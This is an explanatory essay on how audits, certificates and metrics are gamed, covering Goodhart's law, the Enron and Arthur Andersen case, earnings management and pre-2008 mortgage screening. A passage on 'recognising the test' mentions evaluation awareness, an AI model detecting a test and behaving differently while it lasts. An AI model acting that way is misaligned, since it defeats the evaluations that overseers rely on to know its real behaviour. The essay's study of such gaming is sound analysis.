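# How audits and certificates are gamed: from accounting scandals to AI evaluations

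## How a measure fails once it becomes a target

An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria by someone who is not responsible for the thing examined. Societies rely on audits, and on the accompanying certificates and declarations, because most people cannot inspect what they depend on. An investor cannot count the stock in a company's warehouses, and a family living below a dam cannot test the dam.

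When money, market access or legal protection depends on the result of an audit or test, the organisation being examined (the auditee) has a reason to improve that result, and improving the quality being measured is rarely the cheapest way to do it. Gaming means improving the result without improving that quality, whether legally or illegally. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as information once people use it as a target. Investors have met this problem in company accounts and credit ratings, regulators in car emissions tests, and AI developers and their evaluators in tests of AI models.

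### Who checks whom

People use the words audit, certificate and declaration loosely, but they mean different things. In a charity's audit, an outside accountant goes through the books at the end of the year and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product, site or organisation met a standard at the time of the check. The MOT certificate that a British garage issues for a car, for example, covers only the day of the test, so the brakes can still fail a week later. A declaration comes from the responsible party. The maker of a phone charger signs a statement that the charger meets European safety rules and prints the CE mark on it, usually without an outside check first.

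The audit of a large company involves five parties. A standard-setter writes the accounting rules. The company, as auditee, keeps the books and prepares the accounts. An audit firm, as assessor, examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. Investors, lenders and suppliers rely on that opinion. An overseer, now often a public regulator, supervises the audit firm.

The people who rely on an assessor's opinion seldom pay for it. Under the auditee-pays model, called issuer-pays in bond ratings, the organisation being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. The assessor's customer is therefore the party with the most to lose from bad news. A declaration has no assessor, so the only outsider who might check it is the overseer, if there is one.

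### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who first made the point about monetary policy. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the new approach to monetary management that the British authorities adopted in 1971 and the trouble they had in running it. Central banks elsewhere were also starting to target some measure of the money supply, hoping to control inflation by controlling that measure. Each country picked the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown looked worst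 for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation, and never expected anyone to use it seriously. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity need not have been spurious. It can be real and still depend on the institutions that were in place when the data were collected. Goodhart adds that an authority that has set a target would like to claim success, so it may look away when it sees the people it regulates manipulating the figure, a point that matters a good deal for audits.

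Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had a harsher version, probably earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, and the paper was published in 1976. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

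Campbell's examples support both, though he admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Some American police departments, under pressure over their clearance rates (the share of crimes they had solved), left complaints unrecorded until someone had solved them. Plea bargaining could also raise the rates, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. In Chicago, people trusted the census but not the voting returns, even though the returns had far more safeguards. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census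 to decide anything.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) writes that Campbell was looking at how participants exploit a metric, while Goodhart was looking at how an inference about a system breaks down when the rules change. The wording most people now know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability. Goodhart's remark about the money supply had been adapted to audit within about twenty years.

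### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the failure that Strathern's sentence describes but does not explain. In the paper's set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so the regulator uses a proxy M and admits every case in which M reaches a threshold c. For a certificate, c is the pass mark.

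The regressional variant requires only noise. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, selecting for high M also selects for high error. A retailer that keeps only the factories with the best inspection scores will keep some that are good and some that were lucky. If quality and luck are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a factory that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

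In the extremal variant, the proxy works over the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. Either the rule was a simplification that holds only near the cases studied, or a different mechanism operates at the extremes. For example, a lender might find that firms with more cash relative to their short-term debts fail less often. The firm with the highest ratio may have sold its factories and stopped trading, but a rule based on ordinary firms would still make it look the safest.

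In the causal variant, the regulator's own action makes the measure fail. Suppose an inspectorate notices that well-run plants tend to have thorough safety manuals, and sends such a manual to every plant. Having a manual then no longer separates the good plants from the bad, even though no plant manager has done anything wrong.

The adversarial variant is the only one in which another party, with goals of its own, makes the measure fail. For example, a plant manager whose contract depends on passing an audit has a clerk fill in a year of maintenance logs the night before the visit. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the regulator only selects on a metric and someone else exploits that from cases where the regulator creates the incentive with a reward. They call the second kind cobra effects, after the (possibly apocryphal) story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that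 led people to breed cobras.

When certified factories turn out worse than their certificates suggested, that alone does not show that anyone cheated, because some may have passed by luck. A retailer that got rid of every dishonest supplier would still have this problem. Cheating and luck can also combine. An auditee that can pay for five inspections and submit only the best result is deliberately exploiting the random variation between them.

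### A small model of a gamed score

How much damage gaming does depends on something less obvious than the amount of it. Write an auditee's score as

s = q + k × g

where q is its true quality, g is its gaming ability, and k rises with the stakes. Suppose that q and g are independent, so that good auditees are no better or worse at gaming than bad ones. The variance of the score is then Var(q) + k²Var(g), and the share of it that reflects quality is

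Var(q) / (Var(q) + k²Var(g)).

If both variances are 1, the share is 1 with no stakes (k = 0), 0.5 at k = 1, and 0.2 at k = 2. When the share is 1, the score is as good as a direct measurement of quality. The share is also the slope of the best linear prediction of quality from the score, so at k = 2 an auditee that scores 5 points above average is probably about 1 point better than average. Raising the stakes can also change the ranking. A firm with q = 1 and g = 0 outscores a firm with q = 0 and g = 1 when k is 0, but scores 1 to the other firm's 2 when k is 2.

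*Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of a consumer who raises their credit score by spreading spending across several cards. The consumer then uses a smaller share of each card's limit, but is just as likely to default as before.

The harm in the formula comes from the variance of g, meaning the differences between auditees. If everyone games equally, Var(g) is zero, the share goes back to 1, and the ranking is preserved, but a fixed pass mark becomes too lenient. Suppose a standard-setter fixes a pass mark of 60 to admit auditees whose quality is at least 60, and every auditee learns to add 10 points. Everyone whose quality is at least 50 now passes. This wouldn't affect a university that admits the top hundred applicants, but it would lead a bridge inspector to pass bridges that fall short of the standard. The standard-setter could raise the mark to 70, but would need an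 ungamed measurement to know that the inflation is 10 points.

The model is a simpler variant of one in Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019). In their model, each agent has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and a separate gaming ability. As the stakes rise, or manipulation gets easier, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Gaming ability can include willingness to cheat, so a scrupulous auditee has a low g and falls in the ranking as the stakes rise. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the agents' actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. Similarly, a certificate that serves a few specialist buyers well could become less informative to them once a government starts requiring it.

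Someone who relies on such a score can reduce their error by giving it less weight than the data seem to justify. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2020) replaces k with the product of how manipulable the data are and how much weight the user's decision puts on the score. Suppose both variances and the manipulability equal 1, and measure the user's error as the average squared gap between the decision and true quality. A user who takes the score at face value (a weight of 1) has an error of 1, the same as if they ignored the score and treated everyone as average. If the user instead keeps revising the weight until it fits the data that the auditees produce in response, the weight settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The error is smallest, at 0.29, when the weight is about 0.59.

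The best weight, 0.59, is hard to stick to. Once auditees have adjusted to it and are gaming less, the data would justify a weight of about 0.74, so the user is constantly tempted to trust the score more. A bright-line rule, one with an exact numerical cutoff, has the opposite effect to lowering the weight, because it makes a tiny difference in the score decisive.

Gaming ability is sometimes valuable to the person reading the score, though the argument so far assumes it isn't. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a natural experiment in Brazil. Similar students took the same standardised test, some as a low-stakes exam for school accountability and some as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if wealthy families pay for test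 preparation. But the high-stakes scores also predicted students' college performance better. Plausibly, whatever helps a student prepare for an exam also helps at university. Frankel and Kartik allow for this. If the user wants to reward gaming ability itself, their advice reverses and the score should count for more.

So it matters how a measure is gamed. A factory that hires a competent manager to get its records in order before an inspection may well be better run, but forged records are no evidence that a factory is well run.

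### What auditees do

The most respectable form of gaming, and often the hardest to stop, is to do exactly what a rule says while deliberately defeating its purpose. The Texarkana contractors defended themselves by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. Even an honest assessor may be no help, because the file contains nothing false and the fault is a mismatch between what the standard-setter wrote and what the standard-setter wanted.

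A firm can game an audit without changing the rule or the product by choosing a lenient assessor. Where firms choose and pay their own assessors, a firm that expects a bad result can go to someone else, and assessors learn that strict ones lose customers. No report has to contain a lie if assessors habitually resolve doubts in the customer's favour. This leniency can be detected, if at all, by comparing pass rates across assessors who see similar cases.

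Recognising the test means that the thing being tested detects the test and behaves differently while it lasts. Software in a car can do this if the laboratory always runs the same driving cycle. In an AI model, the ability is called evaluation awareness. The measurements are accurate, but the behaviour they describe stops when the test does. Manheim suggests secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric after the fact as defences against manipulation in general, and they suit this form well. They also reduce fairness and trust, which is a bigger problem for audits than for most uses of a metric, because an auditee has to know what a standard requires to comply with it.

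The crudest way to game a measure is to falsify the evidence. Someone invents a reading, a clerk fills in a log afterwards, or the police never write down a complaint. Campbell observed that unrecorded complaints were hard to check because no independent record of them existed. The natural remedy is a back-check, which independently measures a sample of cases again to find out whether the first assessor reported truthfully.

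### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals. Organisations reshape their work so that it can be audited, the auditor checks the paperwork about the controls, and everyone who relies on the result is reassured, whether or not anybody has learned much about the work itself. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) makes a similar argument about British universities, where an exercise that supposedly tests academics' performance really tests, as "everyone knows", how amenable they are to audit. *Audit Culture Revisited* (Shore and Wright, 2015) traces the spread of financial accounting techniques into rankings and performance measures of all kinds, and finds that they weaken professional autonomy. Power had expected government by metrics to end before long. Newfield (2015), in *The Limits of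 the Numerical*, calls this the one false note in a book that elsewhere explains why such optimism would fail.

On a moderate reading of Power, audits drift towards ritual when nobody tests their conclusions, and this fits nearly everything above. Field experiments on factory inspections count against the strongest reading, that audits produce only comfort. Changing who paid the inspectors and whether anyone repeated their measurements made their reports more truthful, which would not have happened if audits were purely ritual. The anthropologists' evidence cannot really settle the question, because it is better at showing how an audit changes people's work than whether its verdicts are accurate.

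## Enron and Arthur Andersen: accounting rules met to the letter

In the 1990s, a clean American audit opinion normally stated that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position "in conformity with generally accepted accounting principles", the accounting rules known as GAAP. An auditor tests samples of transactions, ignores errors too small to matter to an investor, and offers reasonable assurance that the rest is right. The opinion does not cover whether the business is any good. Many investors at the time read it more broadly, as an assurance that the company's profits were real.

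That wording covers both fairness and conformity to rules, and accounts can conform without being fair. In 1969, a US federal appeals court ruled that following the accounting rules is evidence of good faith but does not settle the matter, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). The "critical test" is whether the accounts as a whole fairly present the company's position. Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, and its auditor Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, mostly worked as if conformity were enough. In late 2001 it emerged that some of Enron's most important arrangements did not follow the rules.

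### The 3% rule

Enron grew fast in the late 1990s by investing in projects that would take years to produce cash. More borrowing would have threatened its credit rating, which it needed for energy trading, and selling more shares would have reduced its earnings per share. So it looked for partners to join it in separate entities that could borrow themselves.

Enron's special purpose entities (SPEs), which were partnerships, trusts or companies with a narrow task, only helped it if it did not have to consolidate them, meaning add all of their assets and debts to its own balance sheet. The rules presumed that a company would consolidate an SPE it had sponsored. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's own board commissioned, set out two conditions for avoiding consolidation. An owner independent of the sponsor had to invest equity of at least 3% of the SPE's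 assets and keep it at risk throughout the deal, and that owner also had to control the SPE.

Suppose a company wants to use a pipeline that costs $100 million. It sponsors a special-purpose entity (SPE) to buy the pipeline, with $3 million of equity from an outside investor and a $97 million bank loan. If the investor controls the SPE, the debt stays off the sponsor's balance sheet. If the investor instead puts in $2.9 million and the bank lends $97.1 million, the bank's position hardly changes, but the sponsor has to report all $97.1 million as its own debt.

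The words "at risk" excluded any money the outsider was guaranteed against losing, because an outsider with such a guarantee isn't really an owner. The SPE also couldn't hand the equity back early unless the outsider then topped it up.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, treated 3% equity as the lowest acceptable level and held that the right level depended on the circumstances. But a minimum is easy to aim at, and in 1997 Enron designed an entity called Chewco with equity of almost exactly 3%.

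### Chewco

Chewco's history begins with JEDI, a $500 million investment partnership that Enron formed in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because the two partners shared control, Enron kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership and agreed to buy out the fund's share of JEDI for $383 million. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to consolidate JEDI.

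Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed a new entity, Chewco, with himself as manager. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow and was too junior to trigger disclosure, took the job instead.

Nobody could find an outside investor. By the end of December, Enron and Kopper had settled on three sources of money:

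- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed;
- a $132 million advance from JEDI, the partnership that Chewco was buying into;
- $11.5 million of equity.

Kopper put in only about $125,000 of the equity. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two shell companies. The documents resembled loan agreements but were titled "certificates" and "funding agreements" and provided for "yield" instead of interest, so Barclays could call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. According to Powers and colleagues, this was not unusual for SPEs at the time, and the deal might have passed if it had stopped there.

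But Barclays wanted more security, so it required $6.6 million in cash in reserve accounts, pledged to its repayment. JEDI wired the cash when the deal closed. Barclays could not lose that part of its money, so at most $4.9 million of the equity was at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. Kopper also worked for Enron, and leaving out his $125,000 would have put the outside equity slightly below 3% even without the reserve accounts.

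It is still unclear who knew about the reserve accounts. The Enron officer who signed the letter about them claimed not to remember them, while other people told the inquiry that everyone had discussed them openly. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, testified that his firm knew the $11.4 million came from a bank but did not know about the cash collateral. If that is right, somebody withheld evidence from Andersen. Otherwise, Andersen approved a structure that plainly did not meet the rules. Powers and colleagues could not determine which had happened, because they could not compel witnesses to testify and several of the main ones refused to answer. They also complained that Andersen had not let them interview its staff. Andersen (2002) called this "completely false" and said that it had offered its people but the committee had not cooperated.

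In October 2001, after press reports about Chewco, Enron's staff went back through the documents and found the reserve accounts. Enron and Andersen both concluded that Chewco had never qualified, and on 8 November Enron announced that it would restate its accounts from 1997 onwards. The restatement also covered an SPE belonging to LJM1, a partnership that Fastow managed, which had failed the same equity test. These are the changes that Powers and colleagues give, in millions of dollars:

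| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Reduction in shareholders' equity | Increase in debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 258 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 391 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 710 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 754 | 628 |

The restatement cut Enron's reported profit over the four years by $508 million, or about 19%. Chewco and JEDI account for $405 million of that and for all of the extra debt. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

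What strikes me as oddest about the restatement is how little it would have taken to avoid most of it.

With about $6.7 million more of genuine outside equity and an outsider in control, Enron could have left the same $711 million of debt out of its 1997 accounts without breaking the rule, and investors would have been no better informed.

Another set of SPEs, the four Raptors of 2000 and 2001, came closer to meeting the accounting rules to the letter. LJM2, a second partnership under Fastow, supplied their outside equity. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor on the promise of getting about $40 million back within six months. The Raptors were supposed to hedge Enron's investments. In a real hedge, somebody else agrees to cover the loss if an investment falls in value. The Raptors would have had to pay Enron mainly out of Enron's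 own shares, so Enron was insuring itself.

In the second half of 2000, the Raptors produced $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings. Their hedges failed in 2001, when Enron's shares and its investments fell together. Enron closed the Raptors and on 16 October announced a $544 million charge. It also announced a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, mostly because of errors in accounting that Andersen had approved.

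### Andersen's reasons to say yes

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, roughly $1 million a week by the Senate subcommittee's count. (*Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, gives a total of $47.5 million.) Andersen also billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, so its auditors were auditing structures that their own firm had helped design.

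Andersen's partners had doubts about Enron's accounting. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, briefed the board's audit committee on the company's accounting practices. His notes read: "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". Andersen put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in both 1999 and 2000, citing "form over substance transactions" among its reasons. In February 2001, fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. According to CNN Money (2002), an internal email described the $100 million in fees that Andersen could earn by staying as a primary consideration. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

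None of this proves that the fees bought a particular decision. Rick Antle, a Yale accounting professor, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) in January that there was not yet enough information to tell. The Senate's documents came out later that year and make the case stronger, especially Bass's removal, because it shows that Enron changed who was judging it. The consulting fees drew most of the criticism, and in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. But even without the consulting work, Andersen would have had a $25 million audit fee to lose.

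Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began asking questions, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It gave up its licences to practise, and rival firms bought most of its business. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but according to *Arthur Andersen* in The Washington Times, the damage to the firm's reputation kept it from coming back.

### WorldCom

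Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telephone company whose fraud was much simpler. WorldCom paid other carriers to use their networks. In 2001 and early 2002 its accountants recorded about $3.8 billion of these ordinary running costs as if the company had bought long-lived equipment. A running cost of $100 million reduces that year's profit by $100 million, while $100 million of equipment that lasts ten years reduces it by only $10 million.

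No accounting rule allowed this, and WorldCom had not designed a transaction to fit one. Its internal auditors found the entries by asking what the supposed equipment was. That kind of check can expose falsified records, but it would have done little against the Raptors, because those contracts existed and the problem was their economic substance. Tightening the 3% rule would not have stopped WorldCom's false entries.

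### Small profits and small losses

Enron and WorldCom were extreme cases, but there is evidence that milder gaming was common. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) examined the earnings reported by American companies. If no company adjusted its earnings to avoid reporting a loss, small losses should be about as common as small profits. The paper found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. It also found unusually few small decreases in earnings and unusually many small increases.

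The obvious explanation is that managers about to report a small loss found a way to report a small profit. Investors and lenders react to zero as if it were a legal cutoff. Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) add that the break is larger where meeting the benchmark matters more, which is hard to explain as an accident of the data.

Other researchers doubt that this fully explains the break. The usual method divides earnings by a measure of company size so that large and small companies can be compared, and critics suspect that this division, or the choice of which companies to include, creates some of the break. Companies just above zero may also have worked harder or had better luck, which would also be consistent with the higher cash flows near zero in the original evidence.

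Degiannakis et al. tested the first objection by stripping out the part of earnings that managers can adjust. What remained showed no break at zero, and they reject scaling and sampling as the cause. Their result does depend on separating adjustable earnings from the rest, which no one can observe directly. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, took up the other objection and asked whether companies with small profits were simply responding sensibly to their circumstances. The evidence fitted deliberate loss avoidance better. I would not put

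 a figure on how much of the break is gaming, but it is unlikely to be none of it.

For the working paper *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. The published version, Graham et al. (2005), words this more strongly, stating that 78% admit to sacrificing long-term value. The executives preferred real economic actions, even harmful ones, to accounting adjustments that GAAP allowed. For instance, a company might put off maintenance or delay a worthwhile project. An auditor would have no grounds to object, because the accounts would still record the company's decisions correctly.

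*Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, dates the survey to late 2003, soon after the scandals. Executives may have been reluctant to admit to adjusting the books then, so their stated preference for real actions may partly reflect what they were willing to tell a researcher. Even so, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal conclude in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies chasing earnings targets by legal means destroyed more value than the recent high-profile frauds.

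### Estimating the fraud that nobody catches

Counts of exposed frauds include only those that someone caught, and auditors do not catch most of them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting fraud, and that detection did not rely on investors, the SEC or auditors.

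Andersen's collapse gave the same researchers a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Companies normally choose when to change auditors, so one with something to hide can keep the auditor it has. In 2002 all of Andersen's clients had to switch, whether or not they had anything to hide. This amounted to a very large, unplanned back-check, because the clients came under extra scrutiny as they moved.

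Suppose that in some period fraud comes to light at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the new scrutiny exposed all of it, the true rate was 6% and ordinary detection caught a third of frauds. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, d the usual chance of detection, and a the chance under the new scrutiny. The observed rates are fd and fa, and their ratio is d/a, which equals d if a is 1.

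*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times and that on average 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (Starling Insights, 2023) reports a 41% estimate from the same research for material misstatement of accounts, a broader category that need not involve intent.

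The estimates changed between versions of Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* The 2013 abstract put the yearly chance that a company engages in fraud at 14.5%. The 2014 draft estimated that one-quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven was engaged in fraud. The finding that most fraud goes undetected has been more consistent across versions than any single percentage.

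The 2013 abstract states the main assumption, that the new auditor will "clean house". If new auditors and everyone else missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients, the usual detection rate is even lower than estimated. If they caught 80%, the rate falls from one-third to about 27%. This is why the researchers call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound. But the estimated detection rate could be too low if Andersen's clients committed fraud more often than other companies. If they did so one and a half times as often, the same observed ratio would mean that ordinary detection catches half of all frauds.

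### Rules or principles

Many people blamed the Enron scandal on America's detailed accounting rules. A precise threshold lets the designers of a deal work out the minimum they need to comply, and the training-compute thresholds in some AI laws have the same weakness. The alternative is a principle, such as requiring a company to consolidate any entity whose risks it actually bears. Under that principle, Enron would clearly have had to consolidate the Raptors. In 2003 American standard-setters moved partway towards this approach, replacing the 3% test for many entities with an analysis of who would absorb most of the expected losses.

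The argument for rules is that applying a principle takes judgment, and the auditor making that judgment is paid by the client. If there is a rule, the auditor can tell the client that 2.9% is less than 3%, which leaves little to argue about. With only a principle, the auditor has to say that the deal seems contrary to its spirit, and the client can respond with its own experts or withhold a large fee.

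Chewco is a good test of the argument because its equity condition was numerical, while its control condition required judgement. Once the reserve accounts came to light in 2001, Enron and Andersen soon agreed that Chewco had failed the equity condition. Even the Enron accountant responsible for the deal apparently accepted that there was no reasonable argument that Chewco had met it. Kopper managed Chewco's general partner, but Powers and colleagues, even with help from lawyers and outside accountants, could not say for certain whether he controlled Chewco in the accounting sense, or whether his control would have counted as Enron's.

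Judgement also failed at Enron in areas where no numerical threshold applied. Many of its assets had no market price, so their value in the accounts depended on estimates. In April 2002 the company said that it might have overstated its assets by $14 billion through errors or irregularities.

A standard could combine a rule, as the minimum, with a test of fairness. American law already did roughly this, since the 1969 ruling required accounts to be fair as well as compliant, and the SEC's staff regarded 3% as only a minimum. At Enron, Duncan and his colleagues had to apply the fairness test first, and they approved all of the practices even though they thought many pushed the limits. The same auditors would have applied a stricter principle, and Enron could still have asked for Bass's removal.

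## Credit scores, loan files and ratings before the 2008 crash

Enron's investors relied on one auditor to check the company's books, while an American mortgage in 2006 went through half a dozen checks before it reached an investor. The people who ran each check usually earned more if the loan passed.

A hypothetical hospital porter in Sacramento wants to buy a $300,000 house. A broker, who earns a commission only if the loan goes through, fills in the application. A lender checks the porter's credit score, reads the file, orders an appraisal of the house and pays out the money. A few weeks later, the lender sells the loan to an investment bank, which hires an outside firm to review some of the loans it is buying. The bank then puts several thousand loans into a trust and sells bonds that pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments, a process called securitisation. A rating agency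 grades the bonds, and a pension fund that knows nothing about the porter buys those rated AAA, the top grade.

Subprime mortgages went to riskier borrowers at higher cost. Lenders sold on less than 30% of them in 1995 and more than 80% by 2006, according to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007).

### The 620 cutoff

A FICO score, named after the company that devised it, ranks borrowers by how likely they are to miss a payment, or worse, in the next two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. The formula uses a person's borrowing history but not their income or savings. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, told lenders to be careful with anyone below 620.

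Keys and colleagues used that number as a natural experiment. They argued that investors in subprime bonds used 620 as a rule of thumb, so a lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 620 rather than 619. The two borrowers are otherwise almost identical. Lenders who expect to sell a loan have less reason than those who expect to keep it to find out things that credit scores don't record, such as whether the borrower's job is likely to last, because the buyer pays only for what is in the data. So if selling loans makes lenders careless, borrowers at or just above 620 should do worse than those just below it, the reverse of what their scores predict.

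The test used more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which had been packaged into bonds. The effect appeared in low-documentation loans, where the borrower gave little or no proof of income. About twice as many of these had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. Interest rates and deposits hardly differed between the two groups, but the loans just above 620 were 10–25% more likely to default within two years. With an average default rate of about 5%, that is an extra half to one percentage point. The gap opened about four months into the loans, just after the three-month period in which lenders had to take back any loan that defaulted.

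For fully documented loans, the cutoff was 600. Twice as many loans lay above it as below, but the default rates on the two sides did not differ significantly. This fits the argument, because lenders have less left to find out by asking when a loan is fully documented.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, agree that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but dispute the cause. They trace the cutoff to instructions that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. It did not refuse to buy loans below 620. Both companies also built the cutoffs into underwriting software, which lenders used even for loans they meant to sell elsewhere or keep. A lender following these instructions would examine a borrower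 scoring 619 more closely than one scoring 620, whether or not it sold any loans.

The same paper uses a small model to explain why a sensible lender might want such a cutoff. Suppose a closer look at an applicant costs 1% of the loan and exposes 20% of the people who would default, and that a defaulter repays nothing. For an applicant with a default risk of d, the closer look saves 0.2 × d of the loan on average, so it is worth paying for only if d is above 5%. Even if the lender keeps every loan it makes, the default rate therefore jumps at the cutoff, from about 4% just on the risky side, where the lender looks and turns away a fifth of the future defaulters, to 5% just on the safe side, where it doesn't look.

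The loan data support this account. Bubb and Kaufman's records included loans that lenders had kept, which the original study lacked. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a score of 620, on a base of 23.2%, but the share that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, however, the share sold rose by 2 points from about 81%. The cutoffs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market.

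The two sides also disagree about the evidence from Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict lending laws in 2002 and soon relaxed them. Keys and colleagues found that the jump at 620 shrank while the laws made loans hard to sell and returned afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws restricted risky lending directly, and they found no effect on the share of loans lenders sold.

Keys, Seru and Vig replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), which covered both sold and kept loans. They maintained that securitisation had affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through the speed of sale as well as the share sold. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether private buyers and the two government-sponsored companies formed separate markets. Bubb and Kaufman found that 18% of the smaller loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different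 times, which suggests the markets were not separate.

Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on the cutoff itself. A jump in defaults can't measure how selling loans affects lenders if the chance of selling hardly changes at that score. Securitisation may still have made lenders careless, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the cluster of loans at 620 wasn't gaming, because lenders were checking borrowers more closely where their largest customers had told them to.

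### Income, occupancy and second loans

The porter has a credit score of 621 but earns $4,000 a month, too little for the loan. On an application for a low-documentation loan, which people in the trade called a liar's loan, the broker can write down a higher income, and nobody asks for a payslip.

In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) used one large national bank's complete records of 721,767 loans from January 2004 to February 2008, about 70% of which were low-documentation. They could not look up borrowers' true incomes, so they used the borrowers who had proved their income to work out how it varied with credit score, age, neighbourhood and a few other factors. They then applied the same formula to the low-documentation borrowers. The income these borrowers stated was on average 28.7% above the predicted figure, and the median excess was 20%.

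The formula predicts individual incomes poorly (it explained about 7% of the variation), so it cannot show that a particular borrower lied. The average also depends on the assumption that low-documentation borrowers did not really earn more than similar people who produced their payslips. Self-employed people might well have earned more, so Jiang and colleagues left them out.

A second result, harder to dismiss, is that low-documentation borrowers who stated higher incomes missed more payments, whereas higher incomes went with fewer missed payments among borrowers with proof of income. When the researchers split stated income into the predicted part and the excess, a higher predicted part went with fewer missed payments and a larger excess with more. The effect was strongest for loans from brokers, who earned mainly by volume. Low-documentation borrowers were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points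 more likely to fall behind on their payments, and the details the bank had recorded explained almost none of that gap.

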